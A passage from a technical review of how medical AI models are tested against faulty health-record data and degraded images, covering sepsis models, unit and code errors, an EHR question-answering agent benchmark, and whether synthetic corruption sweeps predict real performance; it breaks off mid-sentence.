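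Version 2 of Epic's model does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on live data from 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. Version 2's range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion. In the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Developers can therefore largely remove a model's dependence on the doctor's suspicion.

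These scores are per visit, based on the highest risk a patient reached. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of version 2, found an AUROC of 0.86 when counting each patient once and 0.62 when counting every prediction. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out patients who became septic within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores that early. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four systems, and their blood counts arrived too late for the model to help.

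## Wrong values, changed codes and inconsistent text in health records

A value with the correct timestamp can still be wrong. A nurse may mistype it, a laboratory may send it in a different unit, or a hospital may store it under a code that was not in the model's training data. Benchmark builders can most usefully distinguish these faults by how much of the data each one affects at once. The examples below are invented, except for the codes.

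| Fault | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | A nurse types a respiratory rate of 29 as 92 | One value |
| Duplicate | Two systems both send the same insulin dose, so the daily total doubles | One dose, or every dose that passes through both systems |
| Wrong-patient entry | A nurse enters the vital signs from bed 4 in the record for bed 5 | A whole set of values that agree with one another |
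| Unit mix-up | A laboratory sends glucose in mmol/L to a column in mg/dL | Every glucose result from that laboratory |
| Code revision | Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, changes from 427.31 in ICD-9 to codes that begin with I48 in ICD-10 | Every patient with the condition after the change |
| New record system | Heart rate changes from item 211 to item 220045 | Every heart rate from that day on |
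| Contradictory note | The diagnosis list omits diabetes, but a note describes years of insulin treatment | One patient, in two parts of the record |

Cleaning the data can introduce errors. In MIMIC-IV, a single dose of a drug may appear as several rows with equal amounts, one for each product the nurse used. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on MIMIC-IV, adds these rows together. Deleting the repeated rows as duplicates would make the recorded dose too small.

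### Random replacement in P-Transformer

The usual synthetic test replaces randomly chosen features with random values. Ruan, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *P-Transformer*, used it to test a model that reads structured data and free text together. P-Transformer turns every cell of the table into a sentence, such as one stating that the patient weighs 70 kilograms. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a second network combines them into a prediction. Clinical notes go through the same process, so both kinds of data have the same form.

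Ruan and colleagues corrupted 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the structured data and left the notes intact. Models then predicted the length of operations at a Singapore hospital, and deaths and length of stay in intensive care in MIMIC-III. P-Transformer, which reads the notes, performed best at every corruption rate, and its performance generally declined more slowly than that of the other models. TransTab, a weaker model that also reads the notes, was robust too. P-Transformer's advantage was larger in the Singapore data, where about 15% of the free text was missing, than in MIMIC-III, where about 65% was missing.

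This suggests that notes can compensate for wrong values in the table. But the notes in the experiment were always correct, which favours any model that reads them. In a hospital, a doctor may copy last year's weight into today's note, or write the note in the wrong patient's record. A fairer test would add errors to some of the notes as well.

Random replacement also produces errors that are independent of each other. The MIMIC-III data had 38 structured features, so a 10% corruption rate corrupts about four per patient and leaves 34 correct ones that may reveal the errors. A wrong-patient entry replaces the heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level all at once, and the new values are consistent with one another because they come from a real person. A unit mix-up shifts every value it affects in the same direction, so its effects don't average out over a large group of patients.

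### Glucose in the wrong unit

For glucose, 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL, so a normal result of 5.5 mmol/L is about 99 mg/dL. If a laboratory sends 5.5 to a column in mg/dL, the model receives a value that would be close to fatal. Hospitals can catch such errors with a range check, which rejects impossible values. A check with limits of 20 and 1,000 mg/dL would reject the 5.5.

Now suppose that a patient in a diabetic crisis has a glucose of 30 mmol/L, or 540 mg/dL. The column receives 30, which is above the lower limit, so the check accepts it. The model then receives a dangerously low glucose for a patient whose glucose is dangerously high. If $g$ is the true glucose in mg/dL, the column receives $g/18$, and the wrong value passes whenever

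$$\frac{g}{18}\ge 20,\quad\text{that is, } g\ge 360$$

The check therefore catches the error in patients with normal glucose but misses it in patients with very high glucose. If the software treats rejected values as missing, the only results left from that laboratory are from patients with very high glucose, and nearly all of those results look low.

Whether a range check catches a unit error depends on how much the conversion changes the value compared with the range of plausible values. The check catches every Celsius temperature in a Fahrenheit column, because no living patient's Celsius temperature would be plausible in Fahrenheit. It misses most weights entered in pounds in a kilogram column. A 70 kg patient is recorded as 154 kg, and with an upper limit of 250 kg, the check accepts the error for any adult who weighs less than about 113 kg.

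Hospitals have better checks for some of these errors than for others. A laboratory that switches units will shift its median glucose by a factor of 18, which is easy to see in a monthly chart. A single weight recorded in pounds won't noticeably change a monthly median, but it may stand out against the patient's earlier weights. A benchmark should run the hospital's checks on the corrupted data before giving it to the model, so that the score reflects only the errors that would get past them.

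### Small inconsistencies in diagnosis codes

Diagnosis codes have no plausible range, because a code is either present or absent. Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of errors in these codes in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*. They used data from All of Us, an American research database, on 6,794 people aged 55 or over, half of whom had dementia. They represented each person's earlier diagnoses as yes-or-no entries for broad groups of codes, such as tuberculosis.

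The researchers treated these data as correct and then changed 5% to 30% of the entries in one of three ways:

- Flip entries at random.
- Flip entries only in some diagnosis groups, for the patients with the most diagnoses in the other groups.
- Change only "no" to "yes", which adds diagnoses and never removes one.

They fitted three types of model to each version. Accuracy and AUROC fell as the noise increased, for every model and method. The models' weights for individual diagnoses changed much more abruptly. The table shows four of the ten largest weights in a logistic regression.

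| Diagnosis group | No noise | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 117 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Block 63 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Block 2 (tuberculosis) | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Block 106 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Khademi and colleagues conclude that even 5% of noise can hide important risk factors. That is true of the noise they added, but 5% is a very high error rate for a rare diagnosis. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have had tuberculosis. Flipping 5% of the entries removes 0.5 true diagnoses on average and adds 49.5 false ones. About 59 patients then have the code, but fewer than 10 of them have had the disease. If 70% of the tuberculosis patients and 50% of the others have dementia, the weight for tuberculosis falls from 0.85 to 0.13.

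The same noise has little effect on the weight of a common diagnosis. If 400 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, 410 have the code after the flips, and 380 of those codes are correct. With the same dementia rates, the weight falls only from 0.85 to 0.75. Differences in how common the diagnoses are could therefore explain why Block 2 lost nearly all its weight at 5% noise and Block 106 lost only a seventh.

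Real coding departments do not mistakenly give a tuberculosis code to one patient in twenty. A realistic test would set separate rates for wrongly omitting and wrongly adding each code. It would also corrupt the records of new patients after the model was trained. Khademi and colleagues fitted their models to the noisy data, so the models' weights mainly show what a researcher might wrongly conclude about risk factors.

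### MIMIC's change of record system in 2008

A change of software can make correct data unreadable to a model. In 2008, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, and the codes for its measurements changed. Most researchers can't study the effect year by year, because the public database hides the real dates to protect patients. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained permission to use the year of each stay in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. Their models are now old, but the experiment still shows clearly how a change of codes can affect a model.

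They predicted death from the first 24 hours of data in 21,877 intensive care stays. For each year from 2003, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. One set of models used 181 laboratory values and vital signs under their original codes, and another used the same data after clinical experts had grouped the codes.

| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
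|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

(LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for data that change over time. The drop is measured from the first test year, 2003.)

The random forest's AUROC fell by 0.29 with the original codes. After the switch, the columns it had learned from were empty, and the new columns had contained nothing during training. The model's input looked much as it would if every monitor and laboratory had failed, although staff were still recording the measurements. Even with yearly retraining, only GRU-D, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover, and it needed about two years of new data.

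The experts' grouping put all codes for the same measurement into one column, which reduced 181 codes to 68 clinical concepts. Items 211 and 220045 both became heart rate. Three MetaVision glucose codes, for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood tests, became one. The program converted values to a common unit before averaging them, since averaging 5.5 and 99 in different units would be meaningless. Grouping also reduced the share of empty cells from more than 90% to 78%. However, the model can no longer distinguish a finger-stick result from a laboratory one.

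Automatic methods did not work as well. Principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few, gave worse results than the original codes. Matching codes by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM still did not recover.

A test that mixed all the years would have hidden most of the problem. With the original codes, the random forest's AUROC was 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, it was 0.86 on a random split and averaged 0.85 on future years. AUROC may also miss slower changes. Nestor and colleagues cite a study of acute kidney injury in which models largely kept their performance over nine years while their calibration worsened.

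EHR foundation models, which developers train once on the coded histories of many patients, could have the same weakness. They learn what a code means from the records that contain it, so they cannot have learned the meaning of a code that the hospital introduces after training. Mapping codes to shared concepts should help for the same reason that grouping did, as long as someone updates the mapping when the codes change.

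Developers can easily test this by renaming one code in an ordinary test set, then ten, then all of them, and running the model with and without the mapping. Few perturbations preserve the label so well, because the patients and their values do not change.

### Questions that the record does not support

Language-model agents use health records differently. A clinician types a question, and the agent writes database queries, reads the results and answers in words. EHR-RobustGym, published in September 2026, tests whether an agent notices when the question contains a mistake. It has 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, of which 1,008 pairs form the test set. In each pair, the clean question has an answer in the database, and the noisy one differs in a single condition that leaves it without one. There are three kinds of noise:

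- **Record-level:** the necessary record doesn't exist. For example, a question concerns the second time that staff documented a heart-rhythm test during a stay, but they documented it only once.
- **Value-level:** the record exists, but the necessary value is missing or contradicts the question. For example, a question concerns the dose in a patient's second insulin entry, which it describes as given, but the nurse had withheld that dose.
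- **Query-level:** the records and values exist, but no combination of them fits. For example, a question concerns the first insulin dose after potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The patient received insulin at 9:00, the high potassium result came at 10:00, and no dose followed.

For a noisy question, the agent must answer "NULL" and have retrieved evidence that the condition fails. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven models without special training. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models.

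| Model | Clean questions | Noisy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| Average | 62.2 | 37.9 |

Scores on clean questions are a poor guide to scores on noisy ones. Gemini and Kimi scored almost the same on clean questions but were 21 points apart on noisy ones. Query-level noise was hardest for all seven models. GPT-5.4 handled 43.2% of those questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for record-level noise and 65.8% for value-level noise. The agents often found the right records but then ignored a condition in the question.

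A model can refuse often without doing well. GPT-4.1 answered "NULL" to 80.6% of the noisy questions but had adequate evidence for only 35.3% of those answers. Qiao and colleagues showed why the clean questions are necessary by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 worked examples of different kinds.

| Training examples | Success on clean questions | Success on noisy questions |
|---|---|---|
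| Clean only | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Noisy only | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

The second version would have ranked first on a benchmark with only noisy questions, although it couldn't answer any clean ones. Longer training on both kinds can raise both scores. After reinforcement learning, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 70.4% on clean questions and 62.6% on noisy ones, and it did just as well on question types it had not trained on.

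Qiao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test on noisy health records, but they changed only the questions, not the database. It therefore tests how an agent responds to a clinician's mistaken assumption, and provides little evidence about how it handles mistyped values, wrong units or entries from another patient. An agent could do well on it and still report a glucose of 30 mg/dL when the laboratory had sent 30 mmol/L.

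The scoring is also strict. One noisy question was about the first potassium result from a patient's first hospital stay, which it wrongly described as including an atrial fibrillation diagnosis. GPT-5.4 replied that the first stay had no such diagnosis and gave the result from the second stay, which had one. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the answer was not "NULL". A doctor who read the whole reply would have learned about the mistake, but one who read only the number might have used a result from more than six years later.

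### When to report a discrepancy

An agent or prediction model should report a discrepancy instead of its usual answer when the answer depends on the disputed fact and the rest of the record doesn't resolve it. It shouldn't stop at every inconsistency, because real records contain so many.

Suppose a record gives a patient's weight as 70 kg on Monday and 154 kg on Tuesday. If a doctor asks for the patient's latest potassium result, the conflict doesn't matter and the agent should answer. If the doctor wants a drug dose based on weight and the record has no other weights, the agent should report the conflict and ask somebody to weigh the patient. If five earlier weights are all close to 70 kg, someone probably entered pounds on Tuesday. The agent can then calculate the dose from 70 kg, but it should mention the suspected error so the doctor can check.

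A model that produces only a risk score can't explain a conflict, but the software around it can calculate the score with each disputed value. If a patient's risk of death is 12% with one value and 13% with the other, staff can use either score. If it is 12% with one and 45% with the other, the software should show them the conflict instead of a single number.

This also helps with the earlier problem of the tripled creatinine. If nothing else in the record casts doubt on the false value, a benchmark shouldn't count a higher risk estimate as an error. But if the previous result was normal and the laboratory has marked the new sample as damaged, a system that accepts the value has made a mistake, because the record contains enough information to question it.

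### Typing errors, deleted words and changes of tone

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on free text with typing errors, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and deleted words. The models had to classify the sentiment of tweets, identify the disease in medical abstracts and answer questions about clinical notes. Relative to the model's original performance, 38 of the 270 results improved, 113 fell by less than 5%, 104 fell by between 5% and 50%, and 15 fell by more than 50%.

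Each classification test contributes four results to these counts, one for each metric, so the counts make the models look slightly more or less reliable than the number of experiments justifies. The 15 worst results also have limited relevance to hospitals, because twelve of them came from the tweets and none from the questions about clinical notes.

Deleting words did the most harm, which is unsurprising because deletion can remove the answer. One question asked how a drug had affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, and the altered version dropped "icterus". The number of errors was also unrealistic. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typing error, but their mildest setting put errors in 10% of the characters of every text.

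Joshi and colleagues compared the models' answers with fixed correct ones, but many clinical decisions have no single correct answer. A better test for these is whether the same change of wording would also affect a clinician. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, using 800 short texts about patients. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound more uncertain or more dramatic. Others turned a case description into a conversation between two AI agents, or into a summary of such a conversation. Four language models and 36 medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come to a clinic, and needed tests or other resources. Three students read each text.

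Gourabathina and colleagues report that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students, based on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to one version predict the answers to the other. But mutual information is low for anyone who gives the same answer in nearly every case, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. For example, a model that recommends it in 2 of 100 cases and never changes an answer would score 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it in half of all cases and changes one answer in five when the wording changes would score 0.28 bits. The student would look more stable despite being the only one who changed any answers. A count of changed answers would be better evidence.

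The researchers did count changed answers for conversations and summaries, and the students' answers changed more than the models'. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and extra resources about 20% less often. The summaries may have left out worrying details, in which case the students were right to change their answers. Disagreement between students may also explain part of the difference in changed answers, because no student read two versions of the same case and their agreement was modest even on the original texts. The shift in the average recommendation is stronger evidence that the summaries affected the students' answers, since disagreement alone wouldn't push the answers in one direction.

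## Whether synthetic sweeps predict performance on real degraded data

A hospital that has to choose a chest X-ray model seldom owns a labelled collection of badly exposed films. A synthetic sweep could stand in for one if its results predicted how the models would perform on such films. Prediction could mean any of the following:

- Ranking: models that do well on the sweep also do well on real degraded data.
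- Size of loss: a model that loses ten points on the sweep loses about ten points on real degraded data.
- Benefit from a remedy: a training method that helps on the sweep helps about as much on real degraded data.

A sweep can correctly rank models by how much performance they lose but greatly overstate the losses. This would happen if every model lost three times as much on the sweep as on real films. A hospital could still use the sweep to compare two products, but not to decide whether to trust a model with films from its mobile X-ray machine.

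### Effective robustness

Better models usually score higher on every test, whether or not the data are damaged. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers of everyday photographs under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A high score on ImageNetV2 therefore mostly shows that a model is a good classifier, not that it is unusually robust.

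Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would reach. Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by rescaling the accuracies and fitting a line to the ordinary models' results. If ordinary models with 80% on clean images score 70% on shifted ones, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

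To see why the correction matters, suppose that ordinary models lose 20 points on a sweep and 10 points on real degraded data.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Sweep accuracy | Real accuracy | Effective robustness, sweep | Effective robustness, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 43 | 47 | +3 | −3 |
| B | 70 | 47 | 63 | −3 | +3 |
| C | 80 | 57 | 73 | −3 | +3 |
| D | 90 | 73 | 77 | +3 | −3 |

Real accuracy has a correlation of 0.97 with clean accuracy and 0.87 with sweep accuracy, so the hospital would have predicted better without the sweep. The sweep's correlation is high only because model D is better than model A on every measure. Models that do better on the sweep than their clean accuracy predicts do worse than predicted on real data, so the sweep reverses the order of their robustness. A sweep is worth running only if it improves on the prediction from clean accuracy alone.

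Effective robustness alone can also be a misleading measure of a remedy, because a remedy can raise it by lowering a model's accuracy on clean images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change the remedy makes to accuracy on the shifted data. In one of their tests, models had to classify similar neighbouring frames of a video correctly. Models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network without that training.

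### Evidence from photographs

Taori and colleagues then tested whether effective robustness on synthetic damage predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. They conclude that synthetic measures predict robustness to natural shifts at most weakly. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but models trained on those corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on newly collected datasets.

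ImageNetV2 contains new photographs rather than noisy or badly exposed ones, so its nearest medical equivalent is external validation at another hospital with good equipment. There was also little effective robustness to predict. Even the accurate models that stood out, most of them trained on far more data, beat the trend by only one or two points, and when values are that close together, small measurement errors can hide a correlation. The correlation of 0.24 is a good reason not to use a sweep to predict how a model will perform on new datasets in general, but it is weaker evidence about whether a sweep predicts performance on underexposed films.

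The result also depends on which corruptions a sweep includes. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much 40 candidate corruptions overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also makes it robust to the other. They used these overlap scores to sort the corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and spatial transformations. They then drew a thousand random benchmarks of each design and, across 21 models, correlated the accuracy lost on these benchmarks with the accuracy lost on five natural datasets.

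| Design of the synthetic benchmark | Average correlation with losses on natural datasets |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from 3 categories | 0.694 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.716 |
| 12 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.740 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.748 |

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70. Correlations were higher when the corruptions were varied and balanced across categories. When some categories supplied many more of the 12 corruptions than others, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. These differences are modest, but those on individual datasets were larger. For a dataset of artistic renditions of objects, the balanced 18-corruption benchmarks reached 0.71, while ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P stayed below 0.57. For ImageNetV2 the order was reversed, with 0.79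 for the balanced benchmarks and at least 0.86 for the older two. The best set of corruptions therefore depends on which real shift the tester cares about.

By this standard, the MedMNIST-C list for chest X-rays is unbalanced. Six of its 13 corruptions change brightness, contrast or gamma, and four add noise. None shifts or rotates the anatomy, although poor positioning is the main reason radiographers reject digital X-rays.

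The correlations of 0.86 and above for ImageNetV2 seem to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same photographs. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of statistic. Laugros and colleagues correlated unadjusted drops in accuracy, and more accurate models tend to lose less on both kinds of test. They checked that the models had comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on extra data, so clean accuracy may still explain part of the correlation.

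### Evidence from driving

Fog, snow and darkness are closer to a hospital's problem than newly collected photographs are, because they degrade the image itself. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in ordinary weather. The researchers compared the models' scores on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on ACDC, a dataset of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

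The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.86 for mean class accuracy, which gives every type of object equal weight, and 0.76 for the overlap between predicted and true regions. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions.

However, the researchers correlated raw scores across models dating from 2015 to 2023. Newer models may simply do better on every street scene, as in the invented example above. The researchers didn't report whether clean accuracy would have predicted the ACDC scores equally well. A high correlation also doesn't show how much performance a model will lose in real conditions. The researchers chose severity 3 as a compromise between levels they considered too weak and too strong, and didn't match it to any amount of real fog.

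Single conditions gave much more varied results.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow was the best predictor, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to people. In a medical benchmark, the tester therefore has to check that models respond to a simulated fault as they do to the real one, even if a radiologist thinks the simulation looks right.

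The three studies can all be correct, since they asked different questions.

| | Task | Real data | Quantity compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Naming the object in a photograph | Newly collected photographs | Effective robustness | 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | Naming the object in a photograph | Five natural datasets | Loss of accuracy | 0.65 to 0.75 on average |
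| Agnihotri and colleagues | Labelling every pixel of a street scene | Bad weather and darkness | Raw scores | 0.76 to 0.86 |

The correlation is highest where the real data are most like the synthetic damage, but this is also where the statistic does least to remove the effect of clean accuracy. These results can't separate the two explanations. Calculating effective robustness for the driving models would separate them, and the only extra data needed are the models' scores on undamaged Cityscapes images.

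### Real and computed photographs of the same X-rays

CheXphoto is almost ideal for directly testing whether synthetic corruptions predict performance on real ones, because it contains both real and simulated photographs of the same chest X-rays. The smartphone photographs in the RoMIA experiment came from this dataset. Doctors send each other such photographs for a second opinion, and many clinics still use film.

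Phillips and colleagues made the largest set of real photographs by mounting a phone on a tripod in front of a monitor and writing an app that photographed 10,507 X-rays from 3,000 patients. Every 250 to 500 X-rays they changed the conditions, for example by moving to another room, opening the blinds or switching from a matt to a glossy screen. A physician also photographed 1,000 of the X-rays by hand with a different phone, varying the angle and distance.

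The computed imitations start from the same 10,507 digital files and come in two versions. One scales the contrast and then the brightness, each by a factor of about 1.1 or about 0.83. The other adds a white patch of glare, the wavy lines that appear when a camera photographs a screen, and a tilt that moves each corner up to 5% towards the centre. A physician checked that the images were still usable for diagnosis after these changes.

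The validation set contains 234 X-rays in all three forms: the digital original, a real photograph and computed versions. Researchers could therefore run a model on each form and compare how much its performance drops. But Phillips and colleagues reported no model results, and no published evaluation appears to have made this comparison. Researchers have tested models on the real photographs and used computed ones, if at all, for training.

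Performance losses on real photographs vary widely between models. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested eight leading entries from a chest X-ray competition on photographs of 668 test X-rays. *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a single network on the same test set.

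| | AUROC, digital X-rays | AUROC, photographs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight competition models | 0.871 | 0.856 | 0.016 |
| Single network | 0.887 | 0.710 | 0.177 |

(The first loss is the published figure, which differs slightly from the rounded scores.) The single network lost eleven times as much as the average competition model, although it was just as good on digital X-rays. Performance on clean images therefore doesn't determine how well a model works on photographs, which leaves a difference between models that a sweep might predict. The competition models each combined between 8 and 32 networks, which may have made them more robust, but Rajpurkar and colleagues left the effect of different training procedures to later work.

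Tests on other real data also give mixed results. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* found that a tuberculosis algorithm's AUROC fell by only 0.014 on phone photographs of films. *CheXternal* tested eight competition models on phone photographs and on X-rays from outside sources. Three did significantly worse than radiologists on the photographs, but none did on the outside X-rays. Since performance on one kind of real shift is an imperfect guide to performance on another, a single synthetic sweep is unlikely to predict both.

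### What caused the loss, and which remedies worked

Chong and colleagues also found out why their network did so badly. They trained a second network to work out how the camera's position had distorted the X-ray, so that a program could straighten it before diagnosis. They trained this second network entirely on synthetic photographs. To make each one, a program warped a digital X-ray, sometimes put a dark screen around it, placed it on a random background picture, changed the lighting, and added blur, noise and compression.

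On the 234 validation X-rays, the diagnostic network's AUROC was 0.889 for the digital originals, 0.821 for the photographs, and 0.893 for the photographs after straightening. The straightened photographs still had glare, screen patterns and noise, so these seem to have had almost no effect on this network, and the geometry accounted for nearly all the loss. A sweep of noise, blur and contrast changes would have missed the main problem. The synthetic images in CheXphoto include a tilt, but at 5% it may be too slight to reproduce the loss, because the X-ray may fill only part of the frame in a real photograph.

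Straightening helped less with photographs of physical films in the validation data, raising the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.791. These films came from other patients, so there are no digital scores for measuring how much of the loss remained.

These results are better evidence about remedies than about ranking. A network trained only on computed photographs brought a large benefit on real ones. In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021) found a similar result with a different remedy. They retrained a diagnostic model on digital X-rays with computed alterations, and used fewer than 200 real photographs to recalibrate the training. The table gives the average AUROC for six findings. The X-rays in the second row came from a different hospital's database than the training X-rays.

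| Test data | Digital X-rays | Photographs, original model | Photographs, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same database as training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Different database | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The retrained model also did better than a model fine-tuned on real photographs, which scored 0.71 on the different database despite learning from about ten times as many photographs. When nine medical residents photographed X-rays with their own phones and monitors, the retrained model again scored 0.75. The benefit varied by finding. Judging by the scores in the test on the same database, retraining recovered about 88% of the loss for collapsed lung tissue but only about 65% for enlarged hearts.

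Training on computed damage can therefore help a model handle real damage, at least when the designer has studied real examples. But neither experiment shows that a gain on computed images predicts the gain on real ones, because both report the benefit only on real photographs. Gains on one type of damage may not fully carry over to another. More than half of the gain from training on MedMNIST-C's corruptions disappeared when the test used a corruption category that the network had not trained on.

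Phone photographs also represent only a limited kind of image degradation. The camera alters a finished, readable X-ray, so a sweep that perfectly predicted the resulting loss in performance might still fail to predict the effect of low exposure or a rotated patient.

### Corrupted validation data in pathology

The best medical evidence in favour of sweeps comes from microscope images. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied nine corruptions at five severities to the validation images of two datasets. The corruptions included compression, pixelation, blur, colour changes, pen marks and air bubbles under the glass. Experts looked at three images from each dataset under all 45 combinations of corruption and severity, which made 135 corrupted images per dataset. They considered at least 127 in each set plausible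 in practice, and could still recognise the correct class in 118 images from one set and 127 from the other.

The researchers then tested whether errors on clean or corrupted validation images better predicted errors on a separate test set. The test images for LocalTCT, a collection of cervical cancer screening images, came from more than six hospitals that had contributed no training or validation images.

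| Dataset | Correlation of test error with clean validation error | Correlation of test error with corrupted validation error |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (lymph nodes) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT (cervical cells) | −0.02 | 0.45 |

(The introduction to the paper attributes the second pair of figures to PatchCamelyon, but the results section and its figure give LocalTCT.)

Unlike the driving study, this one compares the sweep with clean performance, which is the right comparison. On LocalTCT, the corrupted score helped somewhat in choosing a network for new hospitals and the clean score didn't help at all, possibly because the networks performed so similarly on clean images. Eight of the ten convolutional networks had clean error rates within one point of each other, while their error rates on corrupted images were spread over more than five points. A sweep may be most valuable when several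 models look equally good on the ordinary test.

The evidence is still limited. Each correlation rests on 30 points, so the usual 95% interval is about 0.11 to 0.70 for the 0.45 and about −0.38 to 0.34 for the −0.02. The points may also be three training runs of each of ten networks, which would make them not independent and the true uncertainty larger. A correlation of 0.45 also explains only a fifth of the variation in test error. The test images come from different hospitals rather than from faulty slides. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide some support for using a sweep to choose between models that will move to new hospitals, but they don't show that it predicts the effect of a real bubble or a badly focused scanner.

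Other medical comparisons are related but don't show whether synthetic sweeps predict performance on real degraded data. Cheng and colleagues tested vision-language models on simulated artefacts and on real poor-quality retinal photographs, but they applied the simulated artefacts to other kinds of image. In MedFM-Robust, nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations were modality-specific, but both the modality-specific and the generic perturbations were computer-generated.

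### An experiment for images

A first experiment could use the 234 CheXphoto X-rays that already exist as originals, computed versions and real photographs. The tester would run at least 20 models with different designs and training methods on all three. Comparing each model's effective robustness on the two altered sets would show whether the sweep ranks models correctly, and comparing the average losses would show whether it predicts the size of the loss correctly. To test remedies, the tester would retrain several of the models and compare the gains on computed and real photographs.

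With only 234 X-rays, chance would affect every model's score and make the sweep look less predictive than it is. If $r$ is the true correlation between two measures, the expected correlation in noisy data is roughly

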